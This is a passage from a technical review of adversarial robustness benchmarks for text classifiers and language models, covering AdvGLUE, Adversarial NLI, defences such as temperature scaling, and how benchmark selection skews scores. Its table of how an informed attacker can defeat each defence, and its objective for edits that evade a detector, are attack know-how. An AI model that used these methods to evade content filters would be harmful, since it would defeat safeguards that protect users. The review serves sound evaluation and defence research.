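The table's 61% for DeBERTa and its 85% are not directly comparable, because they come from different texts. Deniz and colleagues used 576 examples. Their scores on the individual tasks are consistent with 148 sentiment texts, 148 QNLI pairs, 121 MNLI pairs, 81 RTE pairs and 78 QQP pairs, which add up to 576 and match the public development set with part of MNLI left out. DeBERTa was trained on GLUE and scored on the hidden test set. Prompts and answer formats also affect scores. GPT-4o's 71% is well below the 78% that GPT-4, an older model, scored in 2023.

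Some of the models may also have trained on the answers, and nobody outside the companies that built them can rule this out. AdvGLUE's development set has been public since 2021, and a version added in March 2023 pairs each edited text with its original and names the attack. At least GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 seem unlikely to have memorised the whole set, though, because they got about a third of the sentiment texts wrong.

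Applying the saturation index to these scores gives a rough answer for each part of the benchmark:

| Test | Examples | Best and fifth-best score | Index | Index with the full sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE hidden test set, July 2022 | 4,978 | 65.5%, 56.8% | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| AdvGLUE development set | 576 | 85.4%, 78.0% | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| its sentiment texts | 148 | 85.1%, 79.1% | 0.86 | 0.15 |
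| its RTE pairs | 81 | 96.3%, 90.1% | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| AdvGLUE++ | 38,054 | 68.9%, 62.4% | 0.16 | 0.00 |

(The figures treat a five-task average as if it were a single accuracy, and the last four rows compare only the 20 listed models.)

RTE is the best candidate for real saturation. The best model gets only three pairs wrong, and the top five models' scores differ by at most five pairs. RTE also meets the simpler rule, since 19 of the 20 models exceeded 80%.

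It is harder to judge whether the sentiment texts are saturated. The best model gets nine more texts right than the fifth-best, but a paired test would find that difference significant only if the two models disagreed on no more than 21 of the 148. The highest score a model could realistically reach is also uncertain. A new human reader would probably agree with AdvGLUE's label on no more than about three-quarters of the filtered sentiment texts, so Gemini 3 Flash may already do better than a typical reader, though that would not make the test saturated. In any case, 148 texts are too few to compare leading models, and the full test set of 1,420, public since January 2024, would serve better.

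### AdvGLUE++ separates models for the wrong reasons

AdvGLUE++ is a worse test than its place on the index suggests. It ranks as the best of these tests because it is large, the models' scores are well spread out, and the top score is only 69%. But on its RTE pairs, all 20 models scored between 42% and 58%, when guessing would give about 50%. Grok 4 Fast scored 55.0% on those pairs and 96.3% on AdvGLUE's RTE pairs.

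Wrong labels are a likely cause of Grok 4 Fast's 55% score on these pairs, as they are of GPT-4's low score on the QQP pairs. If Grok 4 Fast were as accurate here as on AdvGLUE's pairs, about 45% of the labels would have to be wrong to produce that score, and the best models would have little room to improve.

The large sample makes this worse in one respect, because meaningless differences become statistically significant. Some models may score higher just because they are less sensitive to edits, and the saturation index can't detect this because it measures only whether scores differ.

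AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ both consist mainly of attacked texts, but Deniz and colleagues also describe AdvGLUE as the "clean" condition and interpret the lower scores on AdvGLUE++ as the effect of attacks. Asante and colleagues compared AdvGLUE++ with the unedited texts in GLUE, which are a better baseline, but they tested only older models (LLaMA-2 and Qwen-2.5).

A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on another model's outputs scored 2.6% on the two sets combined, compared with 56.9% for the ordinary version. Deniz and colleagues call this a collapse of robustness. But guessing would give about 47%, which suggests that the model usually failed to return an answer in the expected form. When a model answers in text, its score depends on whether it follows the format as well as whether it understands the input.

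### Adversarial NLI since 2019

Adversarial NLI has lasted longer, at least in its third round. RoBERTa scored 44.4% on that round in 2019, after training on data from all three rounds. Prompted language models did not do much better at first. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models without instruction tuning in *Lost in Inference*, and even Llama 3.1 405B scored below 70% on round 3's development set.

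The scores since then come from different sets and prompts:

| Models | Round 3 examples | Prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Llama and Mistral models (2024) | development set | with examples | at most 70% |
| Jev (September 2026) | full test set | no examples | 67.7% |
| Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 (November 2026) | unspecified | no examples | 45.5–61.5 |
| The same models | unspecified | with examples | 50.4–66.8 |

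Jev's figure comes from *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, which also gives 81.4% for round 1 and 74.0% for round 2. The rounds still get harder for Jev, seven years after people wrote them to fool BERT and RoBERTa, which have a completely different design. This suggests that the later writers found examples that are hard in general, not just for the models they attacked, although round 3 may also be harder because its passages came from more varied sources.

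The last two rows come from *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) and use macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. With solved examples added to the prompt, each model's best score was 2.4 to 6.8 points higher than its score without them. Gemma 3 27B gained the most of the six models, rising from 60.0 to 66.8 with 24 examples. The paper reports the best of several prompt designs for each model, which inflates the scores slightly. All six scores without examples end in .0 or .5, as accuracies on 200 pairs would, so the evaluation may have used far fewer than the 1,200 pairs in the full test set.

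A benchmark can look unsolved because the testers used a poor prompt. Madaan and colleagues found that their models did poorly without examples in the prompt, improved sharply with just one, and gained little after about ten.

Contamination could have the opposite effect. Nobody can rule it out for Jev, because its training data are not public. Madaan and colleagues trained two models themselves, so they could search the training data for eight-token sequences that also occur in the test. Nearly every ANLI example had at least one match, probably because the passages come from public texts such as Wikipedia, but the researchers found no sign that the overlap raised scores. A match with the passage doesn't reveal the answer, which depends on the writer's statement.

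On this evidence, round 3 is not saturated. The linguist who checked ANLI found doubtful labels in only 3–4% of examples, so the ceiling should be far above 68%. But the scores don't cover the largest models of 2026, and none seem to be available for those models. Developers rarely report ANLI scores any more. Madaan and colleagues noted that GPT-3 was the only major language model whose release paper included a score on a test of this kind. A benchmark can drop out of use well before it saturates, which makes it hard to tell how difficult it still is.

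Ordinary MNLI is much closer to its ceiling. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the pairs on which Llama 3.1 405B was marked wrong and found some ambiguity in every one. For one pair, whose answer depends on how someone feels about Cuba, 31 of 100 people chose the model's label. This supports Nie, Zhou and Bansal's doubts about pursuing higher scores on pairs that people disagree about.

Some other datasets designed to fool models have saturated faster than ANLI. Jev gets 95.5% on HellaSwag, the successor to SWAG, and 91.4% on WinoGrande, a set of sentences with an ambiguous reference. The language model Qwen3.8-27B scores 15 points lower on WinoGrande, so that dataset can still separate some capable models. On PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, Jev gets 85.0%.

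### Does robustness follow from mastering a task?

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) argues that models eventually become robust without special effort. On this view, a model that has mastered a task gives the same answer however the question is asked, so robustness depends mainly on how easy the task is for the model. If this is right, a saturated adversarial benchmark may not need a replacement.

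The study tested nine models on six datasets, ranging from IMDB film reviews to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It posed each of 100 examples per dataset in 24 configurations, which differed in the wording of the prompt, the number of solved examples it included, the randomness of the model's output, and noise such as tabs in place of spaces. A model counted as robust on an example only if it gave the same answer in all 24.

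Performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness across models and datasets. On IMDB, the models were all 95–97% accurate, and they were robust on 81–94% of the reviews. Robustness was lower on datasets where accuracy was lower. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found a similar relationship in an older benchmark of questions about tables, with a correlation of 0.91 across datasets.

Some of this is to be expected, since a model can't be right nearly every time and also change its answer often. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues therefore compare their results with a random baseline. If a model had a 96% chance of being right in each configuration, independently of the others, it would be right in all 24 only

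$$0.96^{24} = 38\%$$

of the time. The models did much better than that on IMDB. But this baseline is easy to beat, because it assumes that all reviews are equally hard. A model that got the same four reviews wrong in every configuration would also be 96% accurate, and it would be perfectly consistent. Beating the baseline mostly shows that errors concentrate on hard examples.

The 92.4% figure also combines easy datasets with very hard ones, which makes a strong relationship likely. It is less informative about how two models compare on the same dataset, which is what a benchmark is for. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a robustness test separated two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss much more clearly than accuracy did. Their accuracies differed by one point, but the larger was robust on 78% of the questions and the smaller on only 56%.

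The most important limit for adversarial benchmarks, which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues state themselves, is that they did not test strong adversarial attacks or any closed models. Their 24 configurations were the same for every example and were not designed to cause errors, whereas an attack searches for a version of each text that does. Suppose that each rewording of a text independently had a 1% chance of changing the model's answer. The model would keep its answer through 24 rewordings 79% of the time and seem fairly robust. An attack that could try 329 rewordings, the average number of queries TextFooler needed per text on Jev, would succeed 96% of the time. The chances are not independent in practice, so the difference would be smaller, but searching would still give the attack an advantage.

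AdvGLUE gives the claim some support, because newer models resist its old edits much better without any defence designed against those edits. However, the edits are fixed, and the attacks that produced them were aimed at BERT and RoBERTa. Jev does very well on ordinary film reviews, but Charmer, which searches for new edits against the model being tested, still made it misclassify nearly all the texts in DecisionRobust.

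## Why do scores rise when defences are tuned to known attacks?

Papers on defences report some very large gains in robustness. In the benchmark built by Wang and Lin, a BERT classifier under attack from TextFooler classified 6.59% of film reviews correctly without a defence, and 41.63% with a defence that changes a single training setting. The defence may have made the classifier better at classifying edited reviews in general, prepared it for TextFooler's particular edits, or kept TextFooler from finding edits that would still work.

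Results with one attack can't separate these explanations. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all attacks that the rules allow, a user wants to know the classifier's accuracy under the worst of them, and

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \text{accuracy}(f, a) \le \text{accuracy}(f, \text{TextFooler}).$$

If TextFooler's edits don't change the correct labels, a classifier's accuracy under TextFooler is only an upper limit on its accuracy under the worst possible label-preserving edits. A defence can raise accuracy under TextFooler a lot without raising this worst-case accuracy.

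### The main kinds of defence

The simplest form of adversarial training is data augmentation. The developer runs an attack on a classifier, adds the edited texts to the training data with their original labels, and trains again. The classifier may then learn to handle the kinds of edits that attack makes and little else.

Generating edited texts is slow, so PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT alter the word vectors instead. For a text with vectors $X$ and label $y$, they look for model parameters $\theta$ that solve

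$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\, y\big)\right].$$

The inner part searches for the shift $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that increases the model's error $L$ the most, and the outer part adjusts the model to reduce the error under that shift. This training doesn't use a text attack, but the shifted vectors rarely correspond to real words, which may be why these methods often help little.

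Synonym-set methods are meant to fix this. DNE and ASCC only shift a word's vector within the region between the word and its synonyms. SAFER classifies many copies of a text with synonyms swapped in at random, then combines the answers. It can also guarantee that certain edits will not change the answer, but only if they are substitutions from its own synonym list. All three methods can overfit to their synonym lists.

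Other methods, known as regularisation, change how confident the model becomes. Label smoothing trains it towards, say, 95% for the correct label instead of 100%. Flooding-X keeps the training error from falling much below a set level. Training-time temperature scaling divides the model's output scores by a number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. These methods can still overfit to known attacks, even though they need neither adversarial texts nor synonyms, because they change the classifier's probabilities, which most attacks use to guide their search.

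### The first common comparison

Until 2021, teams that proposed a defence chose their own attack settings, such as the source of synonyms, the number of queries and the share of words an attack could change. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested ten published defences and one of their own under the same limits. An attack could try up to 50 replacements per word and had to keep sentence similarity at 0.84 or higher. It could change at most 30% of the words in an AG News story, or 10% in an IMDB review, which is much longer. The query limit was 50 times the number of words in the text.

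These are some of the results for BERT on AG News, where the task is to sort stories into four topics:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| Data augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 28.2% | 42.4% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 41.2% | 39.3% |
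| RanMASK (hides random words) | 91.7% | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% |

FreeLB++, the team's own method, is FreeLB without the cap on the size of the shift and with more search steps. It beat FreeLB by 20 points under TextFooler and 23 under TextBugger, but did two points worse under BERT-ATTACK. This may be because the first two attacks took their replacements from a list of similar words, while BERT-ATTACK generated them with BERT. Li and colleagues had found that clean accuracy peaked at five search steps, while accuracy under the same three attacks peaked at 30, and they used 30 for the news stories. The number of steps therefore suited the attacks in the table, and a different number might have worked better against a fourth attack. On IMDB, FreeLB++ led under all three attacks, so its advantage was not limited to one kind of substitution.

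The comparison also measured how much synonym-set defences gain from knowing the attacker's word list. Earlier papers had often given both sides the same list. Li and colleagues built separate lists from different word vectors, then repeated the test with a shared one:

| Defence | TextFooler, separate lists | TextFooler, shared list |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.6% |
| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% |
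| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% |

Undefended BERT scored 19.1%, so more than half of each defence's gain with a shared list depended on sharing the list. Even when the lists were separate, about 70% of the words in the defender's list were also in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. An attacker whose list had no such overlap might do better still. Li and colleagues recommend that future tests hide the attacker's list from the defender, since a real defender can't control which words an attacker uses.

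### A broader benchmark with the same attacks

Wang and Lin left out synonym-set methods for this reason. They tested seven existing defences and a variant of their own on six datasets: two of film reviews (SST-2 and MR), one of paraphrases, one of sentence pairs for inference, and two of multiple-choice questions that require common sense. They attacked with TextFooler and TextBugger at the default settings, except that the multiple-choice questions faced only TextFooler. For BERT on film reviews, the results were:

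| Defence | SST-2, clean | SST-2, TextFooler | SST-2, TextBugger | MR, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.54% | 6.59% | 28.08% | 3.94% |
| PGD | 92.64% | 8.73% | 34.27% | 12.85% |
| FreeLB | 91.98% | 8.57% | 31.80% | 6.66% |
| TAVAT | 92.64% | 10.71% | 34.32% | 8.26% |
| Flooding-X | 89.84% | 11.64% | 30.37% | 5.44% |
| Label smoothing | 91.76% | 12.25% | 39.21% | 13.60% |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.21% | 15.54% | 39.37% | 11.07% |
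| Temperature scaling | 91.71% | 41.63% | 50.85% | 35.27% |
| TTSO++ (their variant) | 91.76% | 43.27% | 53.27% | 38.09% |

On SST-2, temperature scaling appeared to improve robustness much more than PGD did, and it made training only about 1.1 times as long, compared with 6.3 times for PGD. Its gains were smaller on some other tasks. On the inference pairs, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 44.45% to 52.02%, and on one of the multiple-choice sets RoBERTa's rose only from 57.98% to 59.21%.

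TTSO++ is nearly the same defence as ordinary temperature scaling, for which Wang and Lin set the temperature to 10. TTSO++ adds to that temperature half the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. With two labels, the entropy is at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the temperature stays between 10 and about 10.35.

The standard attack libraries contain no attacks from 2021 or later, which limited Wang and Lin's choice, and newer papers still rely on these libraries. In *RTD-Guard*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a detector that flags edited texts before they reach the classifier, and they test it against TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and the tightened version of TextFooler, all from 2019 or 2020. The detector uses a public language model trained to spot replaced words. It hides the five most suspicious words or word pieces in a text and flags the text if the classifier's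 confidence then changes by more than about 0.3. With a threshold that allowed false alarms on 10% of ordinary texts, it caught 96–100% of the edited ones on all three datasets. But the attacks had searched for edits that fool BERT, with no reward for avoiding the detector.

### How a defence can hide the signal

TextFooler relies on the probability of the correct label at every step. If that probability hardly moves, TextFooler can't determine where to edit or whether a replacement has helped.

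Li and colleagues found this problem in defences that classify many altered copies of a text. Such a defence can average the copies' output scores, or count each copy's predicted label as a vote and report each label's share. Under attack by TextFooler, SAFER classified 31.8% of news stories correctly with averaging and 78.6% with voting. The same change raised the accuracy of a version of RanMASK that hides only 5% of the words from 21.5% to 68.6%. The underlying classifier was the same in each case, but with voting, small edits rarely change enough votes to alter the reported shares. Li and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use averaging when they want to prove that a defence works.

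A single classifier can hide the signal by being extremely confident. A classifier computes an output score $l_c$ for each label $c$ and converts the scores to probabilities with

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{l_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Setting it to 0.1 is the same as multiplying every score by ten. The label with the highest score stays the same, so the classifier gives exactly the same answers as before. The probabilities, however, change a great deal. For the review "Perfect performance by the actor", with the same made-up probabilities as in the first section, they become:

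| Deleted word | Probability of "positive", $T=1$ | Probability of "positive", $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 100% |
| perfect | 62% | 99.3% |
| actor | 96% | 100% |
| performance | 97% | 100% |

In the 32-bit arithmetic that many models use, the three values of 100% are identical. TextFooler can still identify "perfect" as important, but it has no basis for choosing whether to try "actor" or "performance" next. It also can't build an attack from two edits that each weaken the classifier's answer, because the first edit appears to have no effect. It can still succeed when a single replacement flips the label.

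Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, tried this on a DeBERTa classifier of short film reviews. They rescaled its scores until its average confidence rose from 97.08% to 99.98%. Its accuracy under TextFooler then rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, even though it still gave every text the same label as before. The ranking of words by importance had become nearly useless to the attacker, and its average correlation with the original ranking was only 0.29.

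Developers can also do this by accident. Raina and colleagues traced one case to gradient normalisation, a training option that makes every update to the model equally large. Updates normally shrink as the errors shrink, but with normalisation, training probably keeps pushing the class scores further apart even after the model classifies the texts correctly.

### A test that exposes the illusion

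The remedy is to undo the scaling before the attack. The tester uses some labelled, unedited texts to find the temperature at which the model's probabilities best fit the labels. The tester then attacks the rescaled model and tests the original on the resulting texts. Rescaling never changes which label has the highest score, so the original misclassifies every text that the rescaled model does.

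For DeBERTa on the film reviews, Raina and colleagues report these accuracies under TextFooler:

| Training | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| No defence, scores rescaled | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| PGD | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| PGD with gradient normalisation | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| ASCC | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| ASCC with gradient normalisation | 54.3% | 15.1% |
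| Temperature 200 with gradient normalisation | 56.6% | 26.8% |

Ordinary PGD and ASCC pass the test in that they don't mask the classifier's weaknesses, but they barely improve its robustness. With gradient normalisation, both appear to triple it, but recalibration removes the entire gain.

Fitting the temperature to unedited texts works less well when a model's confidence is extremely low on every input. For such models, Raina and colleagues search directly for the temperature at which an attack is most effective, which takes many more queries. Both methods need the model's exact scores, so an outside tester can't use them on a service that returns only rounded probabilities.

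Generating the attack texts against a different model doesn't solve the problem either. One defence with gradient normalisation scored 56.5% under TextFooler before recalibration and 18.4% after it. When Raina and colleagues tested it on texts that TextFooler had generated against an undefended DeBERTa, it scored 52.5%. A fixed test set of such texts would have overstated the defence's robustness almost as much as the live attack did before recalibration.

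### Do the large gains pass?

Temperature scaling, the defence that did so well in Wang and Lin's benchmark, comes from the same paper by Raina and colleagues. They divide the model's scores by a high temperature during training only, so the model has to push its scores further apart to reach the same probabilities. When the division stops after training, the model is extremely confident. They hoped that the wider gap would itself make the model harder to fool, and they warn that anyone who measures this has to recalibrate first.

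Without recalibration, a temperature of 200 seemed to raise DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler by 39 points. With recalibration, the gain was nine points. The remaining gain extends to other attacks, such as DeepWordBug's typos, under which accuracy was 35.2%, compared with 21.1% for a model trained the same way at the normal temperature. But on AG News, raising the training temperature from 1 to 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%.

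Wang and Lin describe the illusion and credit temperature scaling with counteracting it, but they don't report recalibrating any model before attacking it. Their MR dataset is the same collection of film reviews, so the two sets of results for BERT at a temperature of 10 are roughly comparable:

| | No defence | Temperature 10 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Lin | 3.94% | 35.27% | 31.3 points |
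| Raina and colleagues, recalibrated | 21.01% | 25.88% | 4.9 points |

The undefended classifiers' scores differ by 17 points, although both teams used TextFooler's default settings, so something else about the tests must have differed too. This makes it impossible to say exactly how much of the 31-point gain is real, but most of it probably isn't. In the tests by Raina and colleagues, rescaling alone, with no defence, raised BERT's score to 45.8%, which is more than temperature scaling achieved in Wang and Lin's tests.

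The gains from label smoothing need the same check, since it lowers the model's confidence. Raina and colleagues did not test label smoothing, but they made a model extremely unsure by rescaling its scores. This raised its accuracy by 3 points under TextFooler and 12 under DeepWordBug. Nearly all of these gains disappeared when they searched for the rescaling temperature that made the attacks most damaging.

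Counting queries doesn't help to detect the illusion, because an attack that has lost its signal keeps trying words until it runs out, which also raises the count. Both benchmarks nevertheless treat a higher count as a sign of robustness. In Wang and Lin's tests of a newer model, BGE-M3, temperature scaling raised TextFooler's average on SST-2 from 91 queries to 163.

### Training on the attack's own output

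Data augmentation can make a model truly more robust to the attack it trains on, so it would pass the recalibration test. The question is whether the gain extends to other attacks. Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa on texts edited by DeepWordBug, then attacked it with DeepWordBug and three attacks that replace whole words. They did this for film reviews and for tweets sorted by emotion:

| Attack | Reviews, no defence | Reviews, trained on DeepWordBug | Tweets, no defence | Tweets, trained on DeepWordBug |
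|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 20.1% | 37.4% | 8.3% | 29.5% |
| PWWS | 20.4% | 26.1% | 11.8% | 9.3% |
| TextFooler | 17.8% | 22.4% | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| BAE | 31.4% | 34.7% | 30.2% | 31.5% |

On the reviews, the gain against DeepWordBug was at least three times as large as the gain against any other attack. On the tweets, accuracy under DeepWordBug more than tripled, but it fell slightly under PWWS and TextFooler. The defence would have looked successful on the tweets if it had been tested only with DeepWordBug.

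The results for TaeBench, the set of edited toxic comments that software filtered and people spot-checked, have a similar limitation. Zhu and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on ordinary comments and then on various additions:

| Added training data | Toxic TaeBench examples missed | Edited harmless comments flagged | Average accuracy on the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.99% | 56.38% | 34.31% |
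| Unfiltered edits | 16.55% | 76.31% | 53.57% |
| TaeBench | 14.58% | 75.05% | 55.19% |
| TaeBench and edited harmless comments | 12.66% | 65.52% | 60.91% |
| The same, with harmless comments repeated for balance | 16.29% | 53.02% | 65.35% |

Training on TaeBench cut the share of missed examples by four-fifths, but the detector also flagged far more harmless comments because it had partly learned to treat edited text as toxic. A program that flags everything would average 50% in the last column, so 55.19% is poor. Adding edited harmless comments, repeated until the two kinds were balanced, brought false alarms below their original level but raised the share of missed toxic examples by less than two points compared with TaeBench alone.

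Filtering the training data made little difference. Training on an equal-sized sample of unfiltered edits worked almost as well for DistilBERT and slightly better for detoxify, another toxicity detector, which missed 22.92%, compared with 23.25% after training on TaeBench. This is a little surprising, because the test examples had passed the same filter as the TaeBench training data. A few wrong labels among hundreds of thousands of training texts apparently do less harm than they would in a test set.

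Zhu and colleagues conclude that this training makes detectors more robust "even against unseen attacks". The test texts were new to the detector, but they came from the same pool of 25 attack recipes as the training texts, and Zhu and colleagues describe no recipe that they kept out of training. They also ran no attack against the retrained detectors. DistilBERT had been the surrogate for many of the examples, which probably inflates its initial miss rate of 75%. For detoxify, which was not a surrogate, the rate fell less steeply, from 54.28% to 23.25%.

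A stricter test would exclude whole families of attacks from training, such as all recipes that edit characters, and then generate new adversarial examples against the retrained detector.

### A defence against single-word edits

A developer can look for the words that most often change a classifier's label, instead of training on the output of many attacks. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025) describes a pair of tools from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that do this. The team, led by Lei Xu and Kalyan Veeramachaneni, used a language model to check whether edited sentences had kept their meaning. Most of the sentences that changed a classifier's label differed from the original by one word, and the same few words kept reappearing. In some applications, about 30 words, or 0.1% of a 30,000-word vocabulary, accounted for almost half of the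 changed labels.

The first tool, SP-Attack, ranks words by how likely they are to change a classifier's answer and tries the highest-ranked first, so it doesn't have to search the whole vocabulary. The second, SP-Defense, retrains the classifier on the sentences SP-Attack produces. The team also introduced a score, *p*, for how well a classifier resists single-word changes. In some tests, attacks succeeded 66% of the time with competing methods and 33.7% of the time with the new system. In others, the difference was as small as 2%.

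Focusing on a few words makes this defence efficient, but it could also cause overfitting. The ranking applies only to the classifier before retraining. Once retraining has weakened the influence of the 30 words, other words may become the most influential, so a fair test has to rank the words again for the retrained classifier. A classifier that scores well against single-word changes may also fail when an attacker changes two words.

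### Attacks designed for the defence

The general remedy is to test a defence with attacks whose designer knows how it works, often called adaptive attacks. A spammer who learns that a filter ignores misspellings will stop misspelling words, and a tester should do the same. For the defences above, the change could be fairly simple:

| Defence | What it can overfit to | How an informed attacker could respond |
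|---|---|---|
| Training on edited texts | The attacks that produced them | Use another kind of edit, and search again after retraining |
| Synonym-set methods | Their synonym list | Choose replacements that aren't on the list |
| Voting by altered copies | Attacks that follow probabilities | Follow the average of the copies' scores |
| Temperature scaling | Attacks that follow probabilities | Recalibrate the scores first |
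| RTD-Guard | Edits made without regard to the detector | Pick words that the detector finds natural, or change more words than it hides |

For a detector, the tester mainly has to change the attack's goal function. If $D(x')$ is 1 when the detector raises the alarm and 0 when it doesn't, the attack should search for an edit with

$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad D(x') = 0,$$

not just for one that fools the classifier. The search will be harder and may force the attack into edits that change the correct label, so the tester also has to check the labels again.

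In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues consider strong adaptive attacks a workable way to evaluate defences when the task is well defined, as in classification. A wrong label is easy to recognise, so software can search for inputs that produce one. But they find that many evaluations of defences lack rigour, and they expect this to get worse for chatbots, where even a successful attack is hard to define.

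Adaptive attacks make results harder to compare. Li and colleagues could compare 11 defences in one table because all of them faced the same attacks under the same limits. If each defence gets its own attack, a score of 50% for one and 40% for another may only mean that the second tester was more skilful or spent more time. An attack may also fail because it is weak, so the score of an unchanged defence can fall years later when someone finds a better attack.

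Repeating the test is also harder. A second team needs the attack's code and the defended model, with its exact scores. Rando and colleagues point out that many influential language models are closed and that their owners update them without notice, so the second team may not be attacking the same system. If it finds fewer successful edits, it can't tell whether the defence is stronger than the first team thought or whether the owner has since patched the model against the published attack.

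## How can a harder test be built that still compares models fairly?

A benchmark maker can make a test harder by keeping only the texts that some model gets wrong. AdvGLUE's transfer filter does this with edited texts, and Adversarial NLI did it with new statements that people wrote over several rounds. But texts chosen this way are hardest for the model used to choose them, so that model and closely related ones score lower than they should.

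### Equal models with unequal scores

Suppose models A and B each misclassify 100 of 1,000 texts, and their errors are independent. On a new test made of A's 100 errors, A scores 0%. B still misclassifies one text in ten, so it scores 90%, the same as before. The new test is therefore harder for A but not for B. A third model with the same original accuracy scores 40% if it shares 60 of A's errors, perhaps because both come from the same base model.

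Real models' errors overlap more than that, because some texts are hard for every model. If 200 of the 1,000 texts are hard, and every model gets 42% of these wrong but only 2% of the other 800, each model still makes 100 errors, 84 of them on hard texts. B then scores 64% on A's errors, so the test is harder for B too, but only because the same texts are hard for both models.

Choosing texts with several models narrows the gap. If six equally good models take part and the maker keeps the texts that at least three of them get wrong, about 99 texts remain:

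| Test | Models that helped choose the texts | Equally good model that did not |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 texts | 90% | 90% |
| Texts that A got wrong | 0% | 64% |
| Texts that at least three of six got wrong | 41% | 58% |

The gap falls from 64 points to 17 but doesn't disappear, because each model's own mistakes still affected which texts were kept. AdvGLUE used a stricter rule, which required an edit to fool all three surrogates, so those surrogates would score 0% on the edits that passed.

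The maker could remove the remaining gap by scoring each of the six models only on texts that at least three of the other five got wrong. In this example, each would then score 58%, the same as the model that took no part. This wouldn't help a model whose answers had guided the edits, because every text in the pool would already have been edited to fool it.

### Filtering with 18 models

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* measured the effect with real models in 2021. The study used AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy examples from a dataset. A chosen model first turns every example into a vector. AFLite then trains many weak classifiers on random subsets of these vectors, drops the examples that enough of them classify correctly, and repeats until few examples drop out. The study filtered four datasets, including MNLI and SNLI, with each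 of 18 models, then scored all 18 on the remaining examples each time.

Filtering with a stronger model generally made the test harder for all models. Most scored 80–90% on the full MNLI set, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest version of DeBERTa, where guessing would score about 33%. The ranking also changed with the filter. A model usually fell several places when it was used as the filter, except for the weakest models, which were already at the bottom.

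Chance explains some of this. When all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few examples can change the ranking, and the best model can only move down. But the penalty seems real, because chance should also have moved some of the middle-ranking models up, and no model rose when it was its own filter.

Stronger filters also kept more of the pairs on which the original five annotators had disagreed. Comparisons between models then depend on the most disputed labels, and ChaosNLI showed that many such pairs have no single right answer. The study suggests that filtering with several different models might reduce the penalty for any one of them, but that disputed pairs would probably remain a problem because every filter favoured them. It also advises against judging a test's difficulty by the score of the model used to build it.

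### How DecisionRobust chose 141 edits

DecisionRobust, the 2026 benchmark for typed decision models, combines several selection models with many held-out ones. It also covers images and injected commands, but its edits to text show the selection problem most clearly. Lan and colleagues built this part in four steps:

1. They edited 1,332 test items from 16 groups of sources, such as film reviews, text messages and product searches, using Jev's answers to guide most of the attacks. This produced 10,093 candidates.
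2. Two language models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered the edited questions without seeing the reference answer. An edit passed only if both of them gave that answer.
3. Lan and colleagues tried the edits on Jev and five other decision models and favoured those that fooled more of the six, while keeping a range of tasks. An edit counted as fooling a model only if the model had been right about the original.
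4. GPT-5 compared the wording of each edit with its original, looking for changes in facts or intent, and a person made the final decision on every text edit.

This left 141 edits of 120 originals, or 1.4% of the candidates. In one of them, Charmer changed a single letter in a film review that ends "this was god awful", turning "awful" into "aiful". Jev's probability for "negative" fell from 100% to 12%. KEV, Bosun and Liquid D1 also switched to "positive", while AutoTrust and OpenJEV still gave "negative" a probability close to 100%.

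The label check in step 2 had a large effect. The table gives the share of originals for which at least one edit succeeded, before any selection by transfer:

| Model | All edits | Only edits that passed the check | Share of successes that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 69.7% | 36.6% | 53% |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9% | 19.5% | 38% |
| KEV | 49.1% | 20.0% | 41% |
| AutoTrust | 48.8% | 12.5% | 26% |
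| OpenJEV | 45.4% | 12.8% | 28% |
| Bosun | 38.9% | 22.5% | 58% |

(The last column is calculated from the other two.)

After Lan and colleagues checked the labels, about half of the apparent successes against Jev remained, but only about a quarter of those against AutoTrust and OpenJEV. Invalid edits, which change the correct answer, transfer well because a competent model changes its answer too. The problem was severe on NevIR, which tests whether a model notices negation when it picks the more relevant of two passages. The success rate against Jev on NevIR fell from 98.0% to 20.4%. Selecting for transfer without checking labels first would have favoured invalid edits.

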